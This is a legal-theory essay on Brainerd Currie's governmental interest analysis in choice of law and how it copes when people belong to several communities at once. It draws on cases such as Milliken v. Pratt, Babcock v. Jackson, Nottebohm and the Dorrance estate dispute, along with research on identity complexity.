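# Membership-triggered interests when people belong to several communities

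## How interest analysis ties a state's concern to its own people

Choice of law is the area of law that determines which community's rule governs a dispute connected to more than one. For example, a driver from one state might injure a passenger in another, or a merchant might sell on credit across a border. If the two places have different rules, the court hearing the case, called the forum, has to choose one. In a series of articles in 1958 and 1959, Brainerd Currie, a law professor at the University of Chicago, developed a method for making this choice called governmental interest analysis. He argued that a court should apply a state's rule only where doing so serves the rule's purpose.

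Many rules of private law exist to protect someone, usually one of the state's own residents, so interest analysis often depends on who belongs where. A membership-triggered interest is a community's claim that its norm applies because the person it protects or binds is a member, wherever the act took place. American states determine membership by domicile, the one place the law treats as a person's permanent home. Religions, nations, professions and online groups also have rules and members, but a person can belong to several at once, and it is far from clear that a method built for states works for these communities.

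### From places to purposes

Currie (1959), in *Notes on Methods and Objectives in the Conflict of Laws*, observed that the problem of choosing between laws would vanish under a single world government, or if every state had the same laws. Because neither is the case, courts need some way to choose, and in the first half of the twentieth century American courts mostly chose by geography. Roosevelt (1999), in *The Myth of Choice of Law*, reconstructs the theory behind this practice, which was largely the work of Joseph Beale. Beale held that a state's law is supreme inside its borders and powerless outside them. Someone who suffers a wrong acquires a right to redress then and there, and can carry it into any other court, like personal property. Beale located the wrong where the last act necessary to the claim occurred, so the law of the place of contracting governed contract cases and the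 law of the place of injury governed injury cases. Two laws could never really conflict, because no two covered the same territory. The results could be odd. If a traveller swallows poison in one state and falls ill while merely passing through another, the second state's law governs.

Currie's complaint went deeper than the odd results. Courts using these rules picked a state without first looking at what its law was for. "We would be better off without choice-of-law rules," Currie wrote, and he offered a procedure in their place:

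1. The court normally applies the forum's own law.
2. If a party suggests another state's law, the court works out the policy behind the forum's rule, and asks whether the forum's relation to the case gives it a legitimate interest in applying that policy.
3. If necessary, the court does the same for the other state.
4. If only the other state has an interest, the court applies that state's law.
5. If the forum has an interest, the court applies forum law, even if the other state has an interest as well.

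If neither state has an interest, Currie would again have the court apply forum law, simply because that is more convenient.

He regarded this as ordinary interpretation. Judges already look to a statute's purpose to decide how it applies in time or to a marginal domestic case, and he wanted them to treat out-of-state facts the same way. Most of the analysis happens in steps 2 and 3, where the judge asks what the rule is for, whom the lawmakers meant to benefit, and whether such a person is before the court.

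The answer to the second of those questions decides whether membership matters. *Immovable Property*, a chapter on land in the conflict of laws, describes a New Hampshire case about a mortgage and a statute protecting married women. The state's supreme court saw two possible purposes for the statute. The legislature might have wanted to regulate conveyances within New Hampshire, in which case the statute would apply to anybody's mortgage there. Or it might have wanted to protect married women domiciled in New Hampshire from pressure by their husbands. The court settled on the second purpose, saw no reason to extend the protection to wives from elsewhere, and upheld the mortgage. It derived the connecting factor, the fact that links a case to a community's rule, from its reading of the statute.

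### A wife's guarantee to a Maine creditor

Currie built his 1958 article "Married Women's Contracts" on *Milliken v. Pratt*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1878. Sarah Pratt, a married woman living in Massachusetts, signed a guarantee of her husband's debts so that he could buy goods on credit from Seth Milliken and his partners in Portland, Maine. Her husband mailed the guarantee to Portland. A Maine statute of 1866 let a married woman bind herself by any contract as if she were unmarried. Massachusetts did not then let married women stand surety for their husbands or for anyone else. It changed that rule in 1874, after Pratt had signed but before the creditors sued.

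The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held for the creditors. It reasoned that the contract was complete only when the Portland merchants had received the guarantee and acted on it, which made it a Maine contract under Maine law. The judges considered the argument for applying the law of the domicile, which continental European jurists favoured. On that view, laws limiting the capacity of wives and minors exist to protect them, so the protection should apply wherever they make a contract, and a creditor can usually see that he is dealing with a woman or a youth and make inquiries. The court gave more weight to the needs of trade. It thought it unjust to make merchants find out, at their own risk, the domicile of everyone who wrote to them and then the law of that domicile. But the judges allowed that if a state still denied married women all power to contract, its courts might treat that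 incapacity as a settled policy "for the protection of its own citizens" and refuse to yield to another state's law.

Currie started from the purposes of the two rules. The Massachusetts rule protected married women from ruinous promises, and a Massachusetts legislature had reason to protect only Massachusetts women, such as Sarah Pratt. The Maine rule held people to their bargains and so protected creditors, and Milliken was a Maine creditor. Both states therefore had an interest, so Weinberg (2005), in *Theory Wars in the Conflict of Laws*, classes the real case as a true conflict, one in which two or more communities each have an interest in applying differing rules. Under Currie's fifth step, a Massachusetts court would have applied Massachusetts law and released Mrs Pratt from her promise, unless it took the repeal of 1874 to mean that the state no longer held the policy. A Maine court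 would have made her pay.

Small changes to the facts can change which states have an interest in the case. Suppose that a Maine wife had signed the same paper for a Maine merchant while both were visiting Boston. Under the territorial rule, Massachusetts law would void her promise. This would protect no Massachusetts wife and would undermine Maine's policy of enforcing such promises. Currie went through sixteen variants like this, and in many of them the state where the contract was made had no interest in the outcome. As Weinberg puts it, a state's physical contact with a case counts only if applying that state's law to the facts would advance its policy.

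### False conflicts and true ones

The visit to Boston is a false conflict, meaning that the rules differ but only one community has an interest in applying its own. (Some courts use the phrase for cases where the two laws are the same, which Weinberg treats as a mistake.) The standard example from the courts is *Babcock v. Jackson*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1963. In September 1960, Georgia Babcock and her friends William Jackson and his wife, all from Rochester, New York, set off for a weekend in Canada. In Ontario, Jackson lost control of the car and hit a stone wall, and Babcock was seriously hurt. An Ontario statute barred non-paying passengers from suing the driver. New York had no such bar, and its legislature had repeatedly refused to enact one. Two lower courts applied Ontario law because the accident happened there, and dismissed her claim.

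The New York Court of Appeals reinstated the suit by five votes to two. As the judges understood it, Ontario's lawmakers wanted to stop passengers and drivers from colluding to cheat insurance companies. The lawmakers had Ontario's insurers and drivers in mind, and a crash in Ontario did not give the province an interest in whether one New Yorker defrauded another New Yorker's insurer. New York's policy of making careless drivers compensate their guests applied directly to two people from Rochester. The court departed somewhat from Currie by referring to the jurisdiction with the "greatest concern" with the issue and to the centre of gravity of the contacts, but its handling of the Ontario statute is a clear example of interest analysis. Judge Van Voorhis dissented, calling the approach a form of extraterritoriality and asking what a court would do with a car full of passengers picked up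 in several states, each with a different rule about suing the driver.

The usual companion case for a true conflict is the Oregon Supreme Court's *Lilienthal v. Kaufman* (1964). An Oregon court had declared Kaufman a spendthrift and put him under a guardian, who by statute could void his contracts, except those for necessaries. In San Francisco, Kaufman borrowed money from a Californian for a venture selling binoculars and signed promissory notes payable in that city. The lender didn't know about the guardianship, and when he asked for his money, the guardian declared the notes void. California had no law limiting a spendthrift's capacity to contract.

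The judges conceded that nearly every accepted principle pointed to California, where the parties had made the contract and were to perform it. They then listed what each state stood to lose. Oregon wanted to protect the spendthrift's family and avoid having to support them with public money. It also had reasons to enforce the notes, since like every state it favours keeping contracts and preventing fraud, and Oregonians who escape their debts will find fewer people willing to trade with them. But its legislature had passed the spendthrift law anyway, and the same court had let Kaufman escape a debt to an Oregon partner in another binocular deal only the year before. California had an interest in seeing its lender paid and in its reputation as a place where contracts hold. The Oregon Supreme Court found neither side's interests clearly more important. It reasoned that "Courts are instruments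 of state policy," so it applied Oregon law and ruled against the lender.

This is almost exactly Currie's fifth step, which he defended by pointing to the limits of judges. For Currie, deciding whether Oregon's families or California's lenders matter more is "a political function of a very high order", which courts in a democracy should not take on and lack the resources to perform well. A judge who applies forum law at least avoids ranking the two states. The drawback is that the winner depends on where the plaintiff can sue. Judges also need discipline to avoid weighing the states' interests, and the Oregon judges did a good deal of weighing before falling back on their own law.

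### The four pairings

With two states and two parties, there are few enough possibilities to list. Suppose state A has a rule that protects defendants, such as Ontario's bar on passengers' suits, and state B has a rule that compensates plaintiffs. Reppy's *Codifying Interest Analysis in the Torts Chapter of a New Conflicts Restatement* (2000) gives the strictest form of the test for an interest. On a question of who bears a loss, a state has an interest only if one of its domiciliaries is a party or is directly affected by the outcome, and its law favours that person.

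| Plaintiff from | Defendant from | Does A have an interest? | Does B have an interest? | Kind of case | Currie's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes, its defendant | No | False conflict | A's law |
| B | B | No | Yes, its plaintiff | False conflict | B's law |
| B | A | Yes, its defendant | Yes, its plaintiff | True conflict | The forum's law |
| A | B | No | No | Unprovided-for case | The forum's law |

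The last column assumes that the suit is in A or B. Babcock and Jackson are in the second row, with Ontario as A and New York as B. Sarah Pratt and Kaufman are both in the third row because each was a defendant from a protective state sued by a creditor from a state that enforced the debt.

In the fourth row, the plaintiff comes from a state (A) whose law would deny the claim, and the defendant from a state (B) whose law would allow it. Each party wants the law of the other's home state. But A's rule is meant to protect defendants from A, and B's rule to help plaintiffs from B, so neither rule's purpose applies here. Currie called such a case "unprovided", and courts later faced it in disputes such as *Neumeier v. Kuehner* and *Erwin v. Thomas*. A reversed version of *Milliken*, with an emancipated Massachusetts wife and a Maine creditor whose own state protects married women, is also unprovided.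 Currie said that version presented "no conflict, and no problem". He was right that there is no conflict, but on the strict domicile test neither state has a reason to apply its law, so a court needs some further ground to enforce the contract, such as the general policy of upholding contracts.

### Rules that follow the place and rules that follow the person

Some rules apply regardless of domicile. If the argument in *Babcock* had been over how Jackson was driving, the judges said, it would be "almost unthinkable" to look anywhere but Ontario. A speed limit protects everyone on the road, residents and visitors alike, and it would not work if drivers from elsewhere could ignore it. Lawyers call such rules conduct-regulating because they govern how people act, and courts usually apply the law of the place where the conduct occurred. Loss-allocating rules determine who bears a loss after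 the event. Typical examples are bars on passengers' suits, caps on damages and immunities between family members. For these rules, courts using interest analysis look to domicile, since the loss falls on people at home and on their insurers.

It is hard to separate conduct-regulating rules from loss-allocating ones. Reppy cites *Hurtado v. Superior Court*, in which the California Supreme Court treated the absence of a cap on damages as a safety measure, reasoning that drivers who face unlimited liability take more care. He objects that by this reasoning any rule that makes a defendant pay regulates conduct, which leaves no loss-allocating rules. New York's courts classify a rule by its primary purpose. They found that a statute imposing strict liability for defective scaffolding was mainly about safety, although it also shifted losses. Reppy accepts that test but adds that if a court cannot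 identify the primary purpose, it should treat the rule as loss-allocating and look to domicile. In his view, few rules broader than a rule of the road regulate conduct, with punitive damages the main exception. He considers even the duty of care in negligence to be mostly about losses, whereas a federal appeals court applying New York's method had classified it as conduct-regulating.

This classification matters because membership largely determines a state's interest in applying one kind of rule but has little bearing on the other. Even where domicile applies, it is shorthand for those the state is concerned about. Weinberg notes that a state that shields defendants may intend to protect enterprises that operate there as well as people who live there.

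### What an interest would be for a community that is not a state

Currie infers an interest from a law's purpose, without reference to territory. A church, a profession or an online forum could have one too, if it has a norm with an identifiable purpose and someone in the dispute belongs to the class the norm protects or binds. The people bound and the people protected may differ. A medical association's confidentiality rule binds doctors, who are members, to protect patients, who mostly are not, while a religious rule about divorce may bind and protect the same couple. In both cases the community's claim to apply its norm follows the member across borders, as Massachusetts law would have followed Mrs Pratt to Portland.

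Kramer's *Interests and Policy Clashes in Conflict of Laws* (1959) joined Currie's method to the idea of a group interest, meaning a claim that people make as members of a union, an industry or a pool of policyholders. Such a claim differs from a private one because it depends on belonging to the group, and from a public one because it often serves the group at everyone else's expense, even when the group presents it as the common good. On Kramer's account, a state's policy emerges after a legislature, court or agency has adjusted individual, group and public claims against one another. A guild's rule may have gone through a similar adjustment among its members, but probably not one that gave outsiders a hearing. The rule can therefore have a clear purpose and clear beneficiaries but less authority than a statute to decide a dispute with a non-member, because a guild's interest in applying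 its rule establishes only that doing so would serve the rule's purpose.

A court can also consult a community about who its members are without letting that community's policy decide the case. Currie distinguishes these two uses of foreign law with the example of a New York worker's widow who claims compensation for his death. The couple married in Italy, so the court may look to Italian law on whether she was his wife, but New York's statute alone determines what a widow receives. Similarly, a court could ask a religious authority whether it considers a couple married, and then apply a civil rule to the dispute.

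Currie's analysis also relies on three assumptions that carry over less easily. He had no need to spell them out, because American states satisfy them well enough. The first is that a person has only one domicile at a time, so each party fits exactly one row of the table. The second is that people do not choose their homes for the sake of a rule, so a court can treat domicile as a plain fact about them. Nothing in the record suggests that Sarah Pratt lived in Massachusetts to escape her guarantees. The third is that each party to a two-state dispute belongs to one of the two states whose rules clash. Other kinds of communities may not satisfy these assumptions. Someone can be a Catholic, a nurse and a Brazilian at once, or convert a month before filing for divorce, or have no religion and be in a dispute with two people who each invoke a different one.

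## What fails when a person can belong to both communities or to neither

The table of four pairings puts every party in exactly one of two states. If a party can instead belong to community A only, B only, both or neither, the plaintiff and the defendant each have four possibilities, which makes sixteen pairings.

### The sixteen pairings

Suppose again that A has a rule protecting defendants and B has a rule compensating plaintiffs. Under the strict test from Reppy, a community has an interest only if its rule would favour one of its own members. A therefore has an interest whenever the defendant belongs to A, and B has one whenever the plaintiff belongs to B.

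| Plaintiff belongs to | Defendant in A only | Defendant in B only | Defendant in both | Defendant in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | False conflict (A) | No interest | False conflict (A) | No interest |
| B only | True conflict | False conflict (B) | True conflict | False conflict (B) |
| Both | True conflict | False conflict (B) | True conflict | False conflict (B) |
| Neither | False conflict (A) | No interest | False conflict (A) | No interest |

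The letter in brackets is the community whose rule the method would apply. Currie's original pairings are the four cells at the top left. The table contains four true conflicts, eight false conflicts and four cases in which no community has an interest.

In Currie's version, the parties' shared home determines which law applies. Reppy notes that many courts have added this result to the Second Restatement, an influential set of principles that otherwise favours the law of the place most closely connected to the case. On loss-allocating questions, these courts apply the law of the parties' common domicile, and they do much the same if the parties come from different states with identical rules. Symeonides, in *Resolving Six Celebrated Conflicts Cases Through Statutory Choice-of-law Rules*, finds "ample support" for the common domicile in four decades of American decisions. One of the six cases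 depended on whether a claim survives the wrongdoer's death. Because the parties shared a California domicile, Symeonides would apply California law and let the suit against the estate go ahead.

Sharing both communities does not settle the matter. If Babcock and Jackson had each belonged to Ontario as fully as to New York, Ontario would have had an interest in protecting its driver and New York an interest in compensating its passenger. That is a true conflict between two people with identical memberships. The parties share at least one community in three of the four true conflicts. Sharing a community still settles the matter in some cells, for instance when the plaintiff belongs to both and the defendant only to B, but it no longer does so reliably.

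A similar problem arises within a single state when two of its statutes conflict, since everyone in the dispute is subject to both. The legal scholar Andrew Bradt argues that courts should use interest analysis here too, instead of construing each statute separately or applying a canon of construction. If he is right, the method can still work when membership doesn't determine which rule applies, but it must then rely entirely on the rules' purposes. A state's legislature can also amend either statute if the courts get it wrong, whereas a church and a profession usually have no common body that could amend the rules of either.

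The other change concerns people who belong to neither community. For Currie, neither community had an interest only when the plaintiff came from A and the defendant from B. The larger table has three more such cases, each involving at least one person from neither community.

The outsider also loses in all four false conflicts that involve one. An outsider who sues loses to A's rule protecting A's defendant, and an outsider who is sued loses to B's rule compensating B's plaintiff. This follows from the strict test. When each party belongs to one of the two states, one could at least say that the loser has a home state whose law might win on other facts.

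### How often each kind would arise

As a simplification, suppose each party belongs to each community with probability p, independently of everything else. A true conflict requires the defendant to be in A and the plaintiff to be in B, which has probability p². Neither community has an interest if both conditions fail, which has probability (1−p)². The remaining cases are false conflicts, with probability 2p(1−p).

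| Chance of belonging to each community | True conflicts | False conflicts | No interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| p = 0.2 | 4% | 32% | 64% |

Most cases are true conflicts when the communities take in nearly everyone. With small communities, neither has an interest in most cases, and nearly all of these no-interest cases involve an outsider. The only no-interest pairing without an outsider is Currie's own, which accounts for p² of them, or 4% when p is 0.2.

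False conflicts are the cases that interest analysis resolves without a tie-break. When memberships can overlap, false conflicts make up at most half of all cases on these assumptions. Under exclusive domicile, if a fraction q of people live in A and everyone else lives in B, the chance of a false conflict is q² + (1−q)², which is always at least half.

Real memberships are not independent. People often get into disputes with others they met through a group, and some groups, such as rival religions, largely exclude each other. If plaintiffs from B face defendants from A more often than chance would predict, true conflicts and no-interest cases both become more common and false conflicts become rarer. The opposite tendency would make the method look better. The percentages illustrate how the result depends on the size of the communities and are not estimates for any real pair.

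### A clash inside one person

Every cell of the table has two people in it, but communities can also make incompatible demands on one person. Gillman, Graber and Whittington describe a wartime example in *Kawakita v. United States*. Tomoya Kawakita was born in California in 1921 to parents born in Japan. He was an American citizen under American law because of his birthplace, and also Japanese under Japanese law because of his parents' nationality. He travelled to Japan in 1939, renewed his American passport there, and registered with the authorities as an American. Later he changed his registration to Japanese, went to China on a Japanese passport and took a job at a prisoner-of-war camp.

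The United States tried him for treason, and he argued that these acts had ended his American citizenship. In *Tomoya Kawakita v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument and upheld his conviction. The Court thought his acts were ambiguous, because a person with two nationalities may use the rights of one without giving up the other, and may "be subject to the responsibilities of both" countries.

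The American claim was clearly membership-triggered, since it reached acts that a citizen had committed abroad. An American court had no difficulty applying American law to them, as Currie's fifth step would recommend. But that step only helps a judge after the fact, and a dual national in wartime has to act before knowing which country, if either, will try him.

Most such clashes are less dramatic. In one invented case, a nurse has two nationalities, is an observant member of a faith, and moderates an online patient forum. The brother of a dying patient in her care, who belongs to none of her five communities, has found her through the forum and wants to know the prognosis. She asks an AI assistant to draft a reply. Her profession requires the patient's consent before she tells anyone, but her faith community expects her to tell the family first. The forum bars individual medical advice,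 and the laws of her two countries differ on what a relative may learn.

The nurse's case has no plaintiff or defendant to look up in the table, but one could still ask whom each norm favours. The consent rule favours the patient, the faith's expectation favours the family, and the ban on advice presumably favours people who use the patient forum. If the patient is an outsider too, none of the people affected belongs to the community whose norm would help them, so on the strict test no community has an interest. Yet all five communities expect the nurse to comply. If a community also has an interest when its norm binds a member, all five have one. Currie did not have to choose between these tests in his leading example, because the Massachusetts rule restricted and protected the same woman.

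Under his tie-break, a court applies its own law. This does not help the nurse either, because she could call any of five sets of norms her own.

Another of Currie's suggestions helps the nurse more. He left room for "restraint and enlightenment" in deciding what a policy requires, and gave the example of Nebraska's limits on small loans. Nebraska at first refused to enforce out-of-state loans with interest somewhat above its own maximum. It later accepted them where the other state's law was similar in principle, reasoning that its limit was meant to keep rates within a reasonable range rather than to insist on one figure. The nurse could read her own norms the same way. A ban on medical advice probably exists to stop people from treating a post as a consultation, so a private reply about a prognosis may fall outside it. The other two norms are harder to reconcile. She can satisfy both her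 profession and her faith community only if the patient agreed beforehand to let the family hear the news first.

Psychologists call her difficulty identity conflict. Jones and Hynie (2017), in *Similarly Torn, Differentially Shorn?*, describe it as a tension within one person that arises when a situation brings up two identities with different norms, values or goals. They asked 116 psychology students in Canada which pair of identities had given them the most trouble, and 89 (77%) named one. But 37 of the answers concerned roles, such as student and employee, while only five concerned ethnicity and nationality and one concerned sexuality and religion. The most common complaint was about managing time, which is a different problem from being told to do two incompatible things.

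Students may also overlook this kind of conflict until someone asks. In a second study, Jones and Hynie assigned roughly a third of 366 students to describe a conflict between ethnicity and nationality, and 49 of that group had experienced one. That is far more than the first study would suggest, although the sample was still undergraduates at one university.

### Four ways of combining memberships

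People with several memberships usually arrange them somehow. Roccas and Brewer (2002), in *Social Identity Complexity*, start from how much overlap a person sees between her own groups. If she thinks that they contain much the same people, her identity is simple. If she accepts that a fellow member of one group may be an outsider to another, it is more complex. Their theory distinguishes four arrangements, which for the nurse's profession and faith would look like this:

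- Intersection: she identifies with the compound group, nurses of her own faith, and sees other nurses and other believers as outsiders.
- Dominance: one membership comes first. She might be a nurse who happens to be religious, and regard all nurses as her own people whatever they believe.
- Compartmentalization: the setting decides, so that she is a nurse on the ward and a believer at worship.
- Merger: she is both at once, and anyone who shares either membership is one of her own.

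Only dominance gives the nurse a fairly direct answer about the brother. If nursing comes first, she asks for the patient's consent. Intersection would help if nurses of her faith had worked out their own norm for such cases, but otherwise it gives her nothing to apply. Compartmentalization relies on the settings staying separate, but the brother's message concerns a patient on the ward, touches on a religious duty to families, and came through the patient forum. Merger keeps all the norms, so they still conflict.

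The four types are less distinct in real people. De Groot, Baggen and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-Scientists in-and-between Research and Practice*, interviewed 17 Dutch doctors who also do research. Asked whether they felt more like a researcher or a clinician, one answered "Neither. I feel like someone standing on a bridge", which is close to intersection. Another described shutting off the research side when talking to colleagues at the practice. A third switched roles within a single conversation and said so aloud. The interviewers found all four types but had trouble identifying merger, because doctors who described being both at once did not do so consistently.

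In *How does ethnic minority youth's dual self‐identification affect the formation of interethnic ties...?*, Chen, Stark and colleagues (2026) report larger numbers from German secondary schools. They analysed three waves of an existing survey of about 2,000 pupils, which measured how strongly each identified with Germany and with the family's country of origin. Between 311 and 354 pupils in each wave identified strongly and about equally with both, a group that includes both compartmentalization and merger. Between 17 and 45 put the German identity first. Only six or seven counted as intersection, but that figure is hard to interpret because pupils had to report fairly weak ties to both countries as well as choose a hyphenated label such as German-Turkish.

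Two pupils with the same pair of memberships may rank them differently, so anyone deciding on another person's behalf, such as a court or an AI assistant, cannot work out the ranking from a list of memberships. How much the ranking affects behaviour is less certain. Chen and colleagues expected it to affect pupils' choice of friends, but found that the types they could compare chose in similar ways. However, their model produced usable estimates for only 13 of 29 year groups, and two of the categories had too few pupils to test.

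Some evidence suggests that the arrangement affects how people treat outsiders like the brother. In *New Kinds of Group Complexity in Intergroup Relations*, Palacio Posada, Chiacchia and Leonardelli review two decades of research in which people with more complex identities tended to be more tolerant of outsiders and more trusting across group lines. These findings are correlations, and Roccas and Brewer's first results suggest that stress also affects how complex a person's identity is, so the same nurse might see her groups differently on a stressful night.

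A community may give little weight to how its members rank it. Kawakita told the trial court that he had felt no loyalty to the United States from March 1943 until late 1945. As the U.S. Supreme Court read the law, his Japanese registration had not by itself ended his American citizenship during that period.

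## The view that one membership should count

The simplest way to deal with a person who belongs to several communities is to count one membership and disregard the rest. American law has long done this with domicile. *An Inquiry Into the Utility of "Domicile" as a Concept in Conflicts* (Weintraub, 1965) quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's classic 1914 description of domicile as the "technically preeminent headquarters" that everyone must have. Holmes thought that recognising two for different purposes would be "a doubtful anomaly". If courts could similarly choose one main membership from a person's nationalities, faith and profession, each party would again belong to one community at most.

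### The case for a single membership

People who lend money to a stranger, or marry one, want to know in advance which rules will apply. This is easier to find out if the stranger has only one legally relevant membership than if she has five, when they have to read five sets of rules and may not learn which set applies until they are in court. The Massachusetts judges in *Milliken* thought that having to discover even a single domicile was hard on merchants.

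Another argument for counting only one membership per person is equal treatment. Suppose again that A's rule protects defendants and B's rule compensates plaintiffs. A person who belongs to both has a community with an interest in helping her whether she sues or is sued, while a person who belongs only to A has one only when he is sued. Counting one membership per person removes that advantage. It also removes a burden of belonging to both, because two communities can no longer tax the same income or conscript the same person.

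The rule would also change how often each kind of case arises. The sixteen pairings shrink to nine, because nobody counts as belonging to both communities, and only one of the nine is a true conflict. In the simple model where each party has an 80% chance of belonging to each community, assigning dual members to A or B by coin toss reduces true conflicts from 64% of cases to 23%. It raises false conflicts, which interest analysis handles best, from 32% to 50%. Even if the view is accepted, however, it replaces some hard cases with others, because cases in which neither community has an interest rise from 4% to 27%. Most of these have a plaintiff from A and a defendant from B, and in most of them at least one of the two was a dual member before the coin toss.

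### How courts find the one that counts

Courts determine domicile by principles that give everyone exactly one domicile at a time. The New Jersey judge Buchanan (1934), in *In Re Dorrance*, listed the ones that lawyers treat as axioms. A person keeps a domicile until she acquires another, which requires her to move and to intend to stay permanently or indefinitely. Anyone who alleges a change has to prove it. A person may have a summer house and a winter house but only one domicile, and her motive for choosing it is irrelevant. Under English law, by contrast, someone who leaves a chosen home for good regains the domicile she had at birth until she settles somewhere else.

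Many treaties and family statutes now use habitual residence instead, which is roughly the place where a person regularly lives. Judges look more at how long and how settled her stay has been than at her plans. There is no agreed international definition. In child abduction cases, Canadian judges consider the child's ties to each country and the circumstances of the move as well as the parents' intentions. A person who is constantly on the move may have no habitual residence, which cannot happen with domicile, but she normally cannot have two. In *IB v FA* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a husband who divided his time between France and Ireland could be habitually resident in only one of them for the purpose of divorce jurisdiction, partly so that people can predict which courts can hear the case.

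Nationality is harder to reduce to one, because each country grants it under its own laws. International tribunals have therefore asked which nationality is dominant and effective, meaning the one that matches the person's actual life. In the best-known case, *Nottebohm*, the court applied a similar test to a man who had only one nationality. Friedrich Nottebohm, a German by birth, had lived and done business in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, soon after war broke out, he became a national of Liechtenstein, which waived its usual requirement of three years' residence, and he lost his German nationality as a result. He then returned to Guatemala. In 1943 the Guatemalan authorities arrested him and handed him over to the United States, which interned him, and Guatemala later took his property. Liechtenstein sued Guatemala on his behalf.

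The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1955 by eleven votes to three. The judges drew on earlier disputes about dual nationals, in which arbitrators had considered habitual residence, the centre of a person's interests, family ties, participation in public life and attachment to the country. Nottebohm had few ties to Liechtenstein beyond a brother there, and he had spent 34 years in Guatemala. The judges concluded that Guatemala did not have to accept his new nationality as a basis for the suit. He was not a Guatemalan national, so the ruling left no state able to bring his claim. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, declined to require such ties in its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection. It kept the practice of comparing a person's nationalities only for cases where one of their own countries brings a claim against another.

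The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal had to make that kind of comparison in Case A/18 (1984). The two countries had set up the Tribunal in 1981 to settle claims after the hostage crisis, and some of the Americans suing Iran were also Iranians. Iran objected that a state does not answer to its own nationals before an international tribunal. The Tribunal accepted claims from those whose dominant and effective nationality was American from the time the claim arose until January 19, 1981. To decide which nationality was dominant, it looked at much the same facts as *Nottebohm*. It also warned that even when a claimant was allowed to sue, their other nationality might still affect the merits. For example, someone who had used Iranian nationality to acquire property reserved for Iranians could have trouble claiming for it as an American.

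### One man with a domicile in two states

Allowing one domicile per person prevents double claims only if everybody agrees where it is. John T. Dorrance, who owned all the stock of the Campbell Soup Company, died in September 1930 and left about $115 million, nearly all of it in shares and other intangible property. The U.S. Supreme Court had held that only the state of domicile could tax the transfer of such property at death. Dorrance had lived in Cinnaminson, New Jersey, since 1911. In November 1925 he and his family moved to Woodcrest, an estate in Radnor, Pennsylvania, but he kept the old house.

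In *Dorrance's Estate* (1932), Pennsylvania's highest court found that Dorrance was domiciled in Pennsylvania when he died. Chief Justice Frazer compared his two households. Woodcrest, in Pennsylvania, had sixteen servants indoors and at least ten more on the grounds, and cost more than $90,000 to run in 1929. Cinnaminson, in New Jersey, had gone from ten servants to two and cost about $6,500. The family held a wedding reception and a daughter's debut at Woodcrest, and Dorrance returned there nearly every night from his office in Camden. He had kept declaring that he was a New Jersey resident, after his lawyer advised him that keeping his domicile there was "largely a matter of intention". New Jersey exempted his company stock from its annual property tax, and its law suited his plans for the inheritance. Frazer held that such declarations could not outweigh how Dorrance lived. A dissenting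 judge replied that someone with two real homes is free to choose between them.

In New Jersey, Buchanan accepted most of the same facts, including that Woodcrest had been the family's actual home for five years. But he thought Dorrance had moved there only for his children's education and his daughters' introduction to society, at his wife's urging, and had always meant to go back. He found the evidence for this "overwhelming", and compared Dorrance to an ambassador, who may live abroad for years without losing his domicile.

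The U.S. Constitution requires states to respect each other's judgments, but only if the first court had jurisdiction. Pennsylvania's power to impose the tax depended on domicile, so Buchanan could decide that question again. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review either state's decision. Each state charged the estate around $17 million, together almost 30% of its value.

The idea that a man has only one domicile then became an argument against giving the estate relief. In a supplementary ruling, *In re Estate of Dorrance* (1934), the New Jersey Prerogative Court did not let the executors deduct Pennsylvania's tax before New Jersey calculated its own. One judge in the 1936 appeal, *Dorrance v. Thayer-Martin*, thought the statute covered a tax that the estate had fought and been forced to pay. The opposing argument was that Dorrance could not have had two domiciles, so Pennsylvania had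 taxed the estate by mistake.

Both courts used almost the same definition of domicile, and a more precise one might have helped. The larger problem was that no court above them would choose between their findings. Churches and professional bodies usually have no higher authority to choose between their findings either. A single forum would at least avoid contradicting itself, although the communities would not have to accept its answer.

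### Why the EU's court refused to rank nationalities

The European Union does have a court above its member states, and that court has twice declined to pick a dominant nationality. Mario Micheletti was a dentist with Argentine and Italian nationality who wanted to practise in Spain. Spain's civil code gave priority to the nationality of the country where the person had last habitually lived, so the Spanish authorities treated him as an Argentine and refused him the residence card available to Community nationals. The Court of Justice ruled against Spain in 1992. It held that only Italy could decide who was Italian, subject to Community law, and that Spain could not add a residence condition before recognising Italian nationality. Otherwise the same Italian might have the right to set up a practice in one member state but not in another.

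*Hadadi* (2009) concerned a couple who both had Hungarian and French nationality. They married in Hungary in 1979 and moved to France the following year. The husband sought a divorce in Hungary, and the wife later sought one in France. EU rules gave jurisdiction to the courts of the spouses' common nationality, and the wife argued that only their more effective nationality, the French one, should count. The Court of Justice found nothing in the regulation to support this. It reasoned that an effectiveness test would depend largely on where people lived, which the regulation already covered under a separate heading. It also said the test would penalise people who had moved within the EU and was too imprecise to be predictable. Either nationality was therefore enough, so the spouses could choose either country's courts.

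Predictability is the main argument for counting only one membership, but here it was a reason not to. Anyone can check a passport, but deciding which of two passports better reflects a person's life may require evidence covering decades. The same court could still insist on one habitual residence in *IB v FA* because that test already depends on where someone's life is centred, whereas nationality is a formal status that people can hold twice. Some religious and professional memberships are easier to verify than others. A nursing register can be checked much like a passport, but belonging to a faith may depend on practice, belief or descent.

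### The current American draft

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, is writing a Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws to replace the second, which dates from 1971. Its approach to domicile is still largely that of Holmes. Under the Institute's 2020 draft of the opening section, *Domicile of Natural and Juridical Persons*, courts presume that a person's domicile is where her life is centred. She generally has only one domicile at a time, and judges establish it from objective evidence rather than her intent. On that approach, Frazer probably had the better argument about Dorrance. The comments allow a court to apply another state's law in the rare case where relying on domicile would be manifestly inappropriate. The pandemic prevented a vote on that draft, but the members approved a later draft of the domicile chapter in 2021.

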